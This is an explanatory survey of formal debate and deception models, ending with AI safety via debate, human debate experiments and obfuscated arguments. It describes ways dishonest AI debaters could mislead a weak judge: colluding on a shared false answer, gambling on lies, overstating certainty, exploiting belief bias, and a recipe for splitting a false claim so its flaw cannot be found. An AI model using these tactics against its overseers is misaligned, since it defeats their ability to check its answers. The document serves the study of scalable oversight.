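1. A winning set with one aspect causes five mistakes, because the opener wins with that aspect alone or with any one other.
2. A winning set with two aspects causes one mistake, in the case where the opener has only those two.
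3. In ten cases the opener has exactly three aspects and should win. A winning set of two aspects covers three of these cases, and a set of three aspects covers one.
4. If no winning set has two aspects, the rule misses at least five of the ten cases. With one such set, it covers at most 3 + 4 = 7, which makes three misses and one wrong win. With two, it covers at most 6 + 3 = 9, which makes one miss and two wrong wins. Three or more such sets already cause three wrong wins.

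In the best rule, aspect 3 does not answer aspect 1, and aspect 1 does not answer aspect 3. The rule would be far worse if every reply were equally good, even though treating replies differently looks unfair when all aspects carry equal weight. If any reply won, the opener would win only when all five aspects favored it, and would lose 15 cases it should win. If no reply won, the opener would win even when only one or two aspects favored it, which happens in 15 cases it should lose.

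The judge can learn more from a reply than the fact it states. Suppose the opener shows aspect 1 and the responder shows aspect 3. The responder would have won by showing aspect 2, so the judge can infer that aspect 2 supports the opener. Glazer and Rubinstein calculate that, when both debaters play well, there is a 75 per cent chance after this exchange that the opener deserves to win, compared with 20 per cent if the responder shows aspect 2 instead. The judge can therefore follow the rule without acting against their own estimate.

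People seem to treat replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine debating whether education was improving in the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students had time to name one city where it had improved. Of 38 students, half chose Manila, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels were each chosen by 21 per cent at most. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of another 62 students chose Brussels. In a debate about television channels, 69 per cent of 58 students thought a report on Wednesday's programmes answered one on Tuesday's better than a report on Thursday's did.

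If people expect a point about Bangkok to be answered with one about a nearby city, a debater who talks about Brussels seems to admit that Manila would not have helped. A reply on a related point avoids that admission and should therefore count for more, even if Bangkok and Manila have nothing in common besides being near each other.

A distant reply counts as an admission only if the expectation exists before the debate. Glazer and Rubinstein note that their model has another equilibrium, in which each debater shows the earliest favourable aspect it can and the judge makes seven mistakes. A designer should therefore announce which replies count.

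The rule also has to be simple enough to state. If it can only distinguish cities in the Far East from the rest, the best rule for taking turns requires the reply to use a city from the same group, and it makes seven mistakes. That is fewer than 15, but more than the four made when a single speaker must show two cities from the same group. So requiring replies to be on topic helps, but letting one side say more can still be better.

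All these mistakes disappear if debaters can make claims as well as show facts. The opener names three aspects that it claims support its side, and the responder wins by showing that one of them does not. The responder can't do this if the opener has three favourable aspects to name, but any other opener has to make at least one false claim. This debate needs only one piece of evidence. The opener can now say something false, but it gains nothing by doing so against an opponent who knows the facts.

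### Feature debates

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. In the model, the world is an endless list of *features*, each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to a question is the value of some function *f* of those features, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

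Both debaters know the whole world. They give their answers simultaneously and then take turns revealing *N* features each, in a random order of play. The judge knows how likely each possible world is, and the judge's final belief is the average value of *f* over the worlds that fit the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to this belief wins. The *debate error* is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

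Kovařík and Carey exclude lies because an opponent could point one out and the judge could then check that feature. But their judge is less careful about omissions and, unlike Grossman's buyers, treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them.

Suppose that whether Hortis fails depends on three features: the minister's promise, the state's finances and the foreign loan. If each debater has three turns, either can reveal all three features without the other's help. A debater who gives the true answer can therefore always lead the judge to it, so the error is zero. The same holds for any question that depends on at most *N* features.

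The guarantee fails when one debater cannot show everything. For example, a machine might work only if all five of its parts work. Each part has an even chance of working, and in fact they all do. With two turns, the honest debater can show two working parts, which raises the judge's belief that the machine works from 1/32 to 1/8. The other debater uses its turns to reveal the colour of the casing, which is irrelevant. Both debaters can predict this, so the best answer to give is a probability of 1/8, although the true value is 1.

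A judge who considered what the debaters left out would avoid this mistake. A single broken part would prove that the machine does not work, so a debater arguing for that conclusion would have shown one if it existed. Since the debater showed none, the judge could infer that all the parts work.

Some facts favour neither side until the judge knows the others. Suppose a lamp is on if an odd number of its four switches are up. All four are up, so the lamp is off. The judge thinks that each switch has only a 1 per cent chance of being up. The judge's belief that the lamp is on then changes as follows:

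| Switches revealed | Belief that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 99% |
| 4 | 0% |

When each debater has two turns, the one who speaks last can get the result they want, either by revealing another switch or by mentioning something irrelevant. The judge is confident throughout, and every statement is true. If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge's belief stays at one half until someone reveals the last switch. Either debater can prevent that, so the error is one half.

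Debaters can also use true facts to waste time. Kovařík and Carey describe a question with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, both real. When one debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the correct answer drops sharply, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix has several parts, answering a single misleading fact can take up several turns.

They suggest comparing results when the debaters speak in a different order. If good debaters can move the judge's final belief by some amount just by speaking last, the debate error can be at least half that amount. A large difference is therefore a warning, but the error can be large even when the difference is small. In the lamp example with even chances, the order makes no difference and the error is still one half.

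Debates work better when each fact is *independent evidence*, meaning that it multiplies the odds by a fixed amount whatever the other facts are. Both sides then show their strongest facts first, and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The remaining error comes from evidence that nobody had time to show, so a short debate favours the side with the single strongest fact. Suppose one side has a single fact that multiplies the odds in its favour by 8, and the other has five facts that each multiply the odds in its own favour by 2. Starting from even odds, a debate with one turn each ends at 4 to 1 for the side with the strong fact. After three turns each the odds are even, and after five they are 4 to 1 for the other side, which is correct given all six facts.

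Kovařík and Carey give these general bounds for *N* turns each:

| Question | Debate error |
|---|---|
| Depends on at most *N* features | 0 |
| Depends on *N* + 1 features | can be 1 in the worst world, and ½ on average |
| Depends on *K* independent pieces of evidence, strongest shown first | at most (*K* − 2*N*)*s*, measured in the logarithm of the odds |
| Feature number *i* can change the answer by at most *L*/2^*i*, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature | at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋ |

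In the third row, *s* is the greater of the strengths of the two sides' last facts. In the fourth, ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. This bound is useful because the debate can get close to the truth long before anyone has revealed every feature.

The published proof of the fourth bound contains a mistake that matters in short debates. It shows that after 1 + 2 + … + *n* turns each, the error is at most *L*(*n* + 2)/2^(*n* + 1). It then treats this quantity as no larger than *L*/2^*n*, which is false for every positive *n*. With six turns each, the proof supports a bound of about 0.31*L*, not the 0.25*L* in the table. The stated bound still holds in long debates, because *n* grows faster than √*N*.

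Even when the verdict is correct, a debater has some choice over which true statements to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can use this choice to pursue other aims while still winning.

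## Suspecting and challenging a dishonest argument

A judge who draws conclusions from a player's silence has to guess what the player knows. The opponent may guess better, and can confront the player during the debate with the argument it seems to be hiding. But the opponent might also be wrong, and then an honest player has to answer a false accusation.

### Opponent models

An *opponent model* is an estimate of the other player's private framework. A seller can use one to pick an argument that the buyer cannot answer, and a buyer can use one to notice that the seller must know about a fault he has not mentioned.

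Some researchers build such models to persuade people, not to catch them lying. In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) describe a health adviser talking to a student who is reluctant to quit smoking but won't say why. The student may fear becoming anxious, eating less and losing too much weight, or may fear eating more and gaining too much. The adviser has to guess which, because the two fears need different answers. Hadoux and colleagues built an automated persuader that makes such guesses from crowdsourced data about people's beliefs and concerns. In a study with human participants, it did better than a system that ignored those beliefs and concerns. A liar could use the same kind of model to choose lies that the listener is unlikely to question.

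In Takahashi and Yokohama's account, a player's model of its opponent contains only arguments and attacks that both players know. The model may therefore be incomplete, but it is never wrong. A player also cannot suspect an opponent of hiding an argument that the player has never heard of.

### Assert, suspect and excuse

The first player opens by asserting the disputed claim. After that, the players take turns and choose from three moves:

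| Move | What it tells the opponent | When a player may use it |
|---|---|---|
| assert | "Here is a counterargument." | The argument attacks something the opponent has said, according to the player's own framework. The player has not asserted it before, and the opponent has not just used *suspect*. |
| suspect | "You said that while hiding this." | The argument attacks something the opponent has said, according to the player's opponent model, and is not *out* in that model. The opponent has not just used *suspect*. |
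| excuse | "I have an answer to that." | The opponent has just used *suspect*. The excuse attacks the argument in the accusation, according to the player's own framework, and that attack is not part of a cycle. |

A player who could either assert or suspect has to suspect.

After each move, the trusting listener updates its private framework in the usual way. It also adds the argument and its attacks to its model of the speaker, and the speaker adds them to its model of the listener.

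If an accused player has no excuse, the dialogue stops at once and that player counts as dishonest, even if it has made no dishonest move. Otherwise, the dialogue ends when neither player can assert or suspect anything more, and the usual test for a persuasion dialogue decides the result.

### The strict professor

Takahashi and Yokohama work through three versions of the conversation about the professor's laboratory. The arguments are:

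- *Generous*: the friend should apply to this laboratory, because the professor is generous.
- *Strict*: the professor is strict, and the friend doesn't want a strict professor. This attacks *Generous*.
- *Grade*: he is not strict, because the student got an excellent grade for a report that was not very good. This attacks *Strict*.
- *Failures*: some of his students failed. This attacks *Grade*.
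- *Promotion*: the friend should apply even though the professor is strict, because he can help with promotion. This attacks *Strict*.

The student knows all five arguments. *Failures* and *Promotion* have no attackers, so they are *in* for her. *Grade* and *Strict* are therefore *out*, and *Generous* is *in*. The friend knows that the professor is strict and that some students failed, and knows that the student knows both. The friend's model of her does not include *Promotion*.

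In the first version, the student honestly says that the professor is generous, but her friend is suspicious and accuses her of hiding how strict he is. She gives her grade as an excuse, although she doesn't believe it shows that he is lenient. The friend's model of her already contains *Failures*, so adding *Grade* also adds an attack on it, and the friend accuses her of hiding the failures. She must answer that accusation immediately, but *Promotion* only answers *Strict*, so she has no excuse. She loses because she defended an honest claim dishonestly when she had an honest defence.

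In the second version, the frameworks are the same but she answers the first accusation with *Promotion*. In the friend's model, *Promotion* is now *in*, *Strict* is *out* and *Generous* is *in*, which clears her. She has not necessarily persuaded anyone, because the friend may still have other objections.

In the third version, she again uses her grade as an excuse, and the friend again mentions the failures. This time she can reply that the failures are only a rumour, because a noticeboard shows that everyone passed. She doesn't believe this reply, because she knows an argument against it (perhaps the notice was about another course). The friend's model doesn't contain that argument, so the noticeboard is labelled *in*, the failures *out*, the grade *in* and the professor's strictness *out*. The friend has no reason left to suspect her, although both excuses were dishonest.

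### When a speaker can clear herself

Takahashi and Yokohama prove that a player accused immediately after an honest move always has an honest excuse. The proof goes as follows:

1. The move was honest, so the argument is *in* in the speaker's own framework.
2. The accusation uses an argument that attacks it in the listener's model. The model is part of the speaker's real framework, so the speaker knows about this attack too.
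3. Since the speaker accepts its own argument, it must reject the one in the accusation.
4. The speaker must therefore accept some other argument that attacks the one in the accusation, and can use it as an honest excuse.

The excuse is itself an honest move, so the same reasoning applies if the listener questions it. In a finite framework without cycles, the exchange eventually reaches an excuse that the listener cannot fault using their model. Reasoning back from that excuse shows that everything the speaker has said is acceptable in the model. This assumes that the listener cannot repeat an accusation. The protocol forbids only repeated assertions, so a designer should also forbid repeated accusations. Otherwise, a stubborn listener could go on making the same one forever.

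The proof also does not account for the condition that an excuse must not be part of a cycle. Suppose the student's only answer to *Strict* is a survey in which the professor's students rated him as lenient. Someone could object that he is so easy-going that he let students fill in the form several times. *Strict* attacks this objection, and so does the fact that the university ran the survey. The objection is therefore *out* for the student, the survey is *in*, and her claim is honest. But the survey attacks *Strict*, *Strict* attacks the objection, and the objection attacks the survey, which makes a cycle. She therefore may not use the survey as an excuse, and the protocol declares her dishonest. Dropping this condition and forbidding players to repeat an excuse would prevent endless circles without declaring her dishonest.

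Their other theorem gives a condition under which the speaker can clear an argument of suspicion even if some of its excuses are dishonest. It applies when the speaker's arguments about the claim form a tree with the claim at the root. The speaker forms a plan for the debate by picking one reply to each possible attack and keeping every attack on those replies. The listener's model gives a similar plan after adding any of the speaker's arguments that would link two arguments already in the model. The speaker can clear the suspicious argument if the speaker's plan contains the listener's plan and answers every attack that the listener's plan leaves unanswered.

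The condition holds in the third version of the conversation. In the friend's model, the line of argument ends with the failures, and the student has the noticeboard as a reply. It doesn't matter that she rejects this reply. A dishonest speaker can therefore escape detection if she has enough replies that the listener cannot fault. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails for the frameworks shared by the first two versions, yet the student clears herself in the second by mentioning promotion.

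### False accusations

If there are no cycles, a player who cannot answer an immediate accusation must have made a dishonest move, by the theorem on honest excuses. Treating players without an excuse as dishonest is therefore justified if opponent models are never wrong. Takahashi and Yokohama say that researchers should also study dialogues in which these models can be wrong.

Suppose Alex claims that the bank will fail, and Charles wrongly assumes that Alex has read about the minister's promise and accuses him of hiding it. Alex has never heard of the promise and has no answer, so he counts as dishonest, although his claim passed the label test when he made it. The more obscure the argument in the accusation, the more likely this mistake is.

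Even a correct model of an opponent can lead to a false accusation if the rules let players pass. Suppose Charles knows that Alex has not heard of the promise, and tells him about it with an ordinary assertion. Alex has no reply and passes. Charles's model of Alex now contains the promise. The definition of *suspect* then allows Charles to accuse Alex of having hidden the promise when Alex made his opening claim. A designer can fix this by requiring the accuser to use the model as it stood when the accused player spoke.

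People may also fail the test because they don't reason by the standard rules for accepting arguments. Hadoux and colleagues chose not to use these rules in their persuasion system because experiments had shown that the rules can be rather poor predictors of people's opinions. Under the protocol, someone who sincerely believes a claim but can't answer every objection to it looks like a liar.

The accuser may be dishonest too. Opponent models are private, so a judge cannot check whether Charles really thinks that Alex knew about the promise. A failed accusation loses Charles only a turn, while a successful one ends the debate. To discourage him from accusing at random, the rules could penalise failed accusations and require some evidence that Alex knew, such as an earlier statement by Alex or a document Alex had cited. Without such evidence, a player who cannot answer should lose the point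 but not be called dishonest.

### Comparing claims with one another

An observer can look for contradictions among a player's own claims without modelling what the player knows. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) describes such a check from Sakama's paper on debate games. The check counts it as deception if a player presents two arguments as acceptable, a path with an odd number of attacks leads from one to the other, and the player was the first to put forward every argument on that path. It would flag the murder suspect whose alibi refutes his own story about the stolen identity card.

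Arisaka and colleagues test the check on the last round of the party game Mafia. Three players remain: a killer, a detective and an ordinary civilian. The detective knows everyone's role. The killer knows that the others are not killers but doesn't know whether either of them is a detective. The civilian knows only his own role. Each player names a suspect, and anyone named by both of the others loses the game for their side. The discussion goes like this:

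1. The civilian guesses that the detective is the killer.
2. The detective says that he is the detective and names the real killer.
3. The killer claims to be the detective and says that the real detective is the killer.

If the civilian now changes his mind and accuses the real killer, his two accusations contradict each other. The check marks him as deceptive, although each accusation was his best guess at the time. But it misses the killer's bluff, because the killer's two claims are consistent.

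A liar can also disguise a contradiction as a change of mind. Suppose a player has made a claim it knows to be false, and later has to reveal an argument that attacks the claim. The player can pretend that the claim also attacks the new argument. The two then look like rival views, and the player can say it used to find the claim more plausible but now prefers the argument.

### Comparing claims with a model of the speaker

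To detect the killer's bluff, Arisaka and colleagues compare his public statements with an opponent model. They give known facts priority over other arguments, so if something that is not a known fact attacks one that is, they reverse the attack. The detective would check the killer's claims in four steps:

1. Take everything the players have said in public, and separately the detective's model of what the killer knows. The model includes the fact that he is the killer.
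2. Work out which sets of arguments one could accept in each.
3. Keep only the statements under examination, which are the killer's claims that he is the detective and that the other player is the killer.
4. Compare the results.

One can accept both claims in the public discussion but neither in the model, because the killer knows his own role. If the model did not give priority to facts, it would also have an acceptable set in which the killer is the detective, and the comparison would be inconclusive.

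The procedure has three possible verdicts. A statement is dishonest if no acceptable set from the public discussion matches any acceptable set from the model. It is honest if the sets match exactly and the observer knows that everything the speaker has just announced is fact. In all other cases the verdict is a question mark. A sincere guess therefore gets a question mark, although it would count as honest under the label test.

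The killer's bluff fails against the detective because the detective already knows who the killer is. The civilian, whose vote is undecided, doesn't know either player's role. If his model of the killer contains only the killer's public statements, it will match the killer's claims, and the verdict will be inconclusive. An observer can expose a bluff about private knowledge only if they already have some of that knowledge.

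The civilian then has to decide whom to trust. In this model, each player gives every other player a trust score. When two players' arguments attack each other and known facts don't settle the matter, the listener sides with the player it trusts more. A verdict of dishonesty can lower a player's score but never raise it, a verdict of honesty can raise it but never lower it, and a question mark leaves it unchanged. Arisaka and colleagues don't specify how large the changes should be. A civilian who has come to trust the killer in earlier games will vote against the detective.

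Scores like these give players a reason to be vague. The killer could suggest that the other player may be bluffing, rather than claim to be the detective himself. He doesn't know whether the game includes a detective, so the suggestion contradicts nothing he knows, and no observer can prove it dishonest. He keeps his reputation, which is useful if the same people play again.

### Distrustful listeners

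Trust also matters in the work of Ştefan Sarkadi, who summarises three models of deception in the 2020 volume of Castagna and colleagues' handbook. His players have a *theory of mind*, meaning they reason about each other's beliefs, desires and intentions. Unlike an opponent model made up only of arguments, this includes what the other player is trying to achieve.

One of the models is a computer program that plays a car dealer and deceives a customer to sell a particular car. Another represents an interrogation in which the suspect builds a story from arguments the interrogator should find convincing, and both use what they think the other knows. The remaining model adds uncertainty to the dealer's situation. The speaker estimates its chance of success from the listener's trust, its own communication skill and its confidence in its understanding of the listener's mind.

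The interrogation model is the only one that represents how a listener might detect deception, and the only one that Sarkadi and his co-workers had not implemented. Sarkadi distinguishes detecting a lie from merely tending to disbelieve people. When his group ran the model with uncertainty, strongly sceptical listeners were prone to *unintended deception*, in which a listener is deceived although the speaker did not try to deceive anyone. This could happen, for example, if a listener rejects a true statement and concludes that the opposite is true. A designer who tells a judge to be suspicious of everything may therefore cause new mistakes.

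### Signs of lying and hiding

In a large online debate, nobody may have a good model of each participant. Kontarinis and Toni, in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, looked for signs of dishonesty in how people take part. Their frameworks contain supports as well as attacks, and each argument has a strength between 0 and 1. A user lies by stating an attack or support that is not in the user's private framework. A user hides by passing while holding one that would change the strength of the disputed claim. They measured three things:

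- *Activity* is the share of a user's turns that are not passes.
- *Opinionatedness* is the net change that the user has caused in the strength of the claim, divided by the total of all the changes regardless of direction. A user who raises the strength from 0.2 to 0.7 and later lowers it from 0.5 to 0 scores 0, and one who only ever raises it scores 1.
- *Classifiability* is how closely the user's contributions match the nearest of several known groups of opinion.

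They expected liars to be more active, more opinionated and harder to classify than the average user, because liars invent whatever helps their side. They expected hiders to be less active but more opinionated than average, because hiders speak only when it helps their side.

They found no collection of real debates in which anyone knew who had been dishonest, so they simulated 100,000 debates. Each had 12 users, four from each of three opinion groups. The program copied each attack and support from a group's framework to each member's own framework with 90 per cent probability. In each group, one user was always honest, one could lie, one could hide and one could do both. Users chose the move that most helped their side at that moment. When no move helped, users who could hide passed, and the others had to make a truthful move that hurt their side if they had one.

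The program then used these signs to predict which users had lied or hidden more than average:

| | Lying | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly | 163,408 | 211,514 |
| Flagged wrongly | 73,829 | 193,378 |
| Cleared correctly | 726,681 | 613,497 |
| Missed | 236,082 | 181,611 |

Of the users flagged by the test for lying, 69 per cent had lied more than average, but the test found only 41 per cent of all such users. The test for hiding was correct for 52 per cent of the users it flagged and found 54 per cent of those who hid more than average. Kontarinis and Toni call the results preliminary but say they seem to confirm their expectations. The evidence is weaker for hiding, because that test classified 69 per cent of all users correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would have classified 67 per cent correctly. The test for lying classified 74 per cent correctly, compared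 with 67 per cent for a program that never flagged anyone.

Liars would probably be harder to detect in real debates. Every simulated user came from a known group, so few honest users had unusual opinions. A real debater with an original view would be hard to classify and might look like a liar. Liars who knew about the test could also pass more often or occasionally make a point for the other side.

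Dishonest users may also be rarer than in the simulation, where half of all users were able to lie. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 users are liars and the test works as well as before. It would flag about 20 of the liars and about 88 honest users, so more than four in five flagged users would be innocent. A moderator could reasonably use such a flag to decide whom to question, but not whom to exclude.

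## Checking the claim that honesty wins an AI debate

A moderator who suspects a user of lying can ask someone else who knows the subject. People overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do may have nobody to ask except another AI system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed making that second system an opponent. Their debate works as follows:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
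2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

During training, a system debates against a copy of itself, and the training reinforces whatever wins. Afterwards, users need only the opening answer, since a system trained this way should choose an answer it could defend. Nobody assigns the sides, so a debater never has to argue for an answer it rejects, unlike Bob, who was told to argue that Hortis would survive.

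The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and the best strategy is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can determine whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

### How a weak judge can decide hard questions

A judge can settle a very large question if the debaters narrow it down to one small step. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The correct answer is 25, but one debater, the claimant, says 26. The other, the challenger, asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range. The two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one is false, and the challenger picks a false one. The claimant then has to split that half in the same way, and so on:

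| Range in dispute | Correct count | Claimed count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 76–88 | 2 | 3 |
| 76–82 | 1 | 2 |
| 80–82 | 0 | 1 |
| 80–81 | 0 | 1 |
| 81 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and, at the end, that 81 is 9 × 9 and therefore not prime. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits. A claimant who starts with the correct total can give correct counts all the way down, so the challenger never finds a false one.

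To work out how far this method can go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that can make only quick checks. "Quick" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The longer the debate, the harder the questions it can settle:

| Statements in the debate | The answer is "yes" if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| none | the judge can work it out alone | P |
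| one | some statement by the claimant passes the judge's check | NP |
| two | the claimant has a statement that passes whatever the challenger replies | Σ₂P |
| a number that may grow with the question, within the same kind of limit | the claimant can force a win from the first statement to the last | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides played perfectly. The proof uses a textbook result that any PSPACE question can be restated as a two-player game whose ending is quick to check. The debaters play that game, and the judge checks the ending.

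The judge sees only one path through all the possible arguments. But each debater chooses its statements knowing where the other paths lead, so the result of one path is evidence about the rest. Similarly, a beginner can tell which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by counting the score at the end of one game.

Irving and colleagues also tried a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the image, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only the three pixels each debater revealed. The debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal, as in Kovařík and Carey's feature debates. The judge recognised 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels of the pen stroke. In debates, the honest debater won for 88.9 per cent of images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and had to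 succeed with only one. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won for only 74.4 per cent. Designers should therefore make debaters commit to an answer before they argue.

The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only parts of the pen stroke, so the honest one could not show that ink was missing where an 8 would have had it.

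### Four assumptions

The theorem describes perfect play before a reliable judge. To conclude that trained AI systems will be honest, a designer needs four assumptions, and a debater can take advantage of any that fails:

| Assumption | Dishonest move if it fails |
|---|---|
| The debaters have unlimited computing power | Defend a false claim with an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find |
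| The judge is right about small steps | Lead the debate to a step the judge will get wrong |
| The game is zero-sum | Agree with the opponent on a false answer |
| Training reaches the best strategy | Tell a lie that the opponent has not learned to refute |

In the prime-number debate, the challenger has to identify which of the two counts is false. A debater with unlimited computing power can count the primes itself, but a real one may detect that the total is wrong without being able to find which half contains the mistake. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may also be able to tell lies that only it could refute. Using two copies of the same system removes this difference in strength but does not help when neither copy can find the flaw.

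Judges, like other people, tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. If a judge is certain that finance ministers always keep their promises, a debater can steer the debate about Hortis to that point and win there. A vote among several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but not if they share a bias. Judges may also have to check steps that contain terms they don't understand, which could let a debater slip in a step that only looks logical.

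**The zero-sum game.** Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters for an honest exchange, because nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward. The debaters could tell the same consistent lie and both be rewarded. They wouldn't need a bribe, like the one Alex used to get Charles to lose the bank debate, because the scoring rule itself would reward collusion.

During training, two honest debaters may get so little practice at exposing lies that they forget how. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this cycle.

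Debaters that fall short of the best strategy may also gamble on a lie when they are about to lose, like the losing bluffers discussed earlier. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could discourage this by giving scores between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner. Suppose a debater expects to score −0.2 if it stays honest. A lie with a 10 per cent chance of raising its score to 0.2 and a 90 per cent chance of lowering it to −1 would give it −0.88 on average, so it does better by staying honest and losing narrowly.

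### What people did when they played

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) describes debates in which people took the place of the AI systems. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

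At first the debaters could write whatever they liked. These debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and kept repeating their most persuasive point. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem into claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

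The researchers divided the debate into rounds to make evasion harder. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's. They then chose one disputed objection as the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

These rules made ambiguity a bigger problem. Suppose a debater claims that the state can cover the bank's debts. If the challenger says the debts are too large, the debater replies that it meant only those due this year. If the challenger says paying those won't save the bank, the debater replies that it meant all the debts.

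The researchers introduced *cross-examination* to prevent this. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate turned to later. In the bank example, the challenger asks the copy which debts it means. If the copy says all of them, the challenger brings up the state's finances, and if it says this year's, the challenger argues that paying those is not enough. If the opponent later gives a different meaning, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction. Xydis's theorem on unstated premises had to assume that speakers keep to their original meaning, whereas cross-examination gives them a reason to do so.

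The rules let a debater ask the same question roughly ten times and show the judge only the answer it prefers, so an honest debater has to be consistent as well as truthful. Human debaters can't be copied, so in some debates a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered in place of a copy.

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, it also extends debate from PSPACE to the class NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are far too long for anyone to read. This result again requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

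Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described further problems and rules in December 2020:

| Dishonest move | Rule introduced in reply |
|---|---|
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent may turn the debate to whether the claims support the answer |
| Returning to the same question to prolong the debate | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next subject |
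| Overstating how certain a claim is | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Without the last rule, a debater could win by exaggerating. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 per cent while the other says 99.99. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the exaggerator wins 98 per cent of the time. A logarithmic score also takes account of how far apart the two probabilities are. The exaggerator then scores about 0.02 more than the honest debater when the claim is true but about 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 less.

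The team mostly tested its rules in-house and revised them after each failure. Its results show which dishonest moves are possible, but not how often they would work.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

None of these rules stopped the *obfuscated argument*, a false argument with so many steps that an honest opponent cannot find the flawed one with reasonable effort. The dishonest debater doesn't know which step is flawed either.

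Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A computer can quickly prove that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A liar who says it is prime can claim that it has no factor between 2 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false, because every number that is not prime has a factor in that range. But an honest debater who could always tell which claim was false could keep dividing the range until it found the factor. Refuting the lie is therefore as hard as factoring the number. (Barnes and Christiano leave out the square root. Without it, the honest debater could always name a false claim, because one factor of RSA-2048 is below the square root and the other is above it.)

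Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. But they found they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no way to distinguish these from honest arguments.

They also give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim P, the liar picks a statement Q that neither debater can settle, and replaces P with two claims:

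- If Q is true, then P is true.
- If the first claim is true, then P is true.

Together, these claims imply P. When P is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if Q is true, and the second if Q is false. The liar can then split each claim in the same way with a new unsettled statement. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. Splitting P ten times gives 1,024 claims, of which one is false. The liar doesn't have to write out all of them, because each round of the debate needs only the two parts of the claim in dispute.

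Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the debate has time to check only one. The honest debater can only choose at random, so it finds the false step once in 1,000 debates on average. If an argument stands whenever nobody finds a flaw, the liar wins the other 999. Checking ten steps raises the chance of finding the false one to 1 in 100, and a 90 per cent chance would require checking 900.

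A heavier penalty is not a practical solution. By the earlier formula for bluffs, a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure deters a liar only if the penalty is at least 999 times the gain from winning. The same penalty would also apply to an honest debater who made one mistake in a long argument.

Random challenges work better when an argument can survive a few errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the claim is false, so at most 49 of 99 papers support it, but a debater says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 are misreported, so checking one at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If the debater instead says that 50 do, only one paper may be misreported, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. A designer should therefore ask how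 many steps would have to be false before the conclusion failed.

### Why the judge cannot reject every long argument

A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody can find a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments. But if the judge rejects every long argument that might contain a flaw, a liar can defeat a true claim by saying there must be a mistake somewhere. In both cases, one debater says a long argument is sound, and the other says it is flawed but cannot say where. Almost every step the judge checks will be correct, whether the argument is honest or not.

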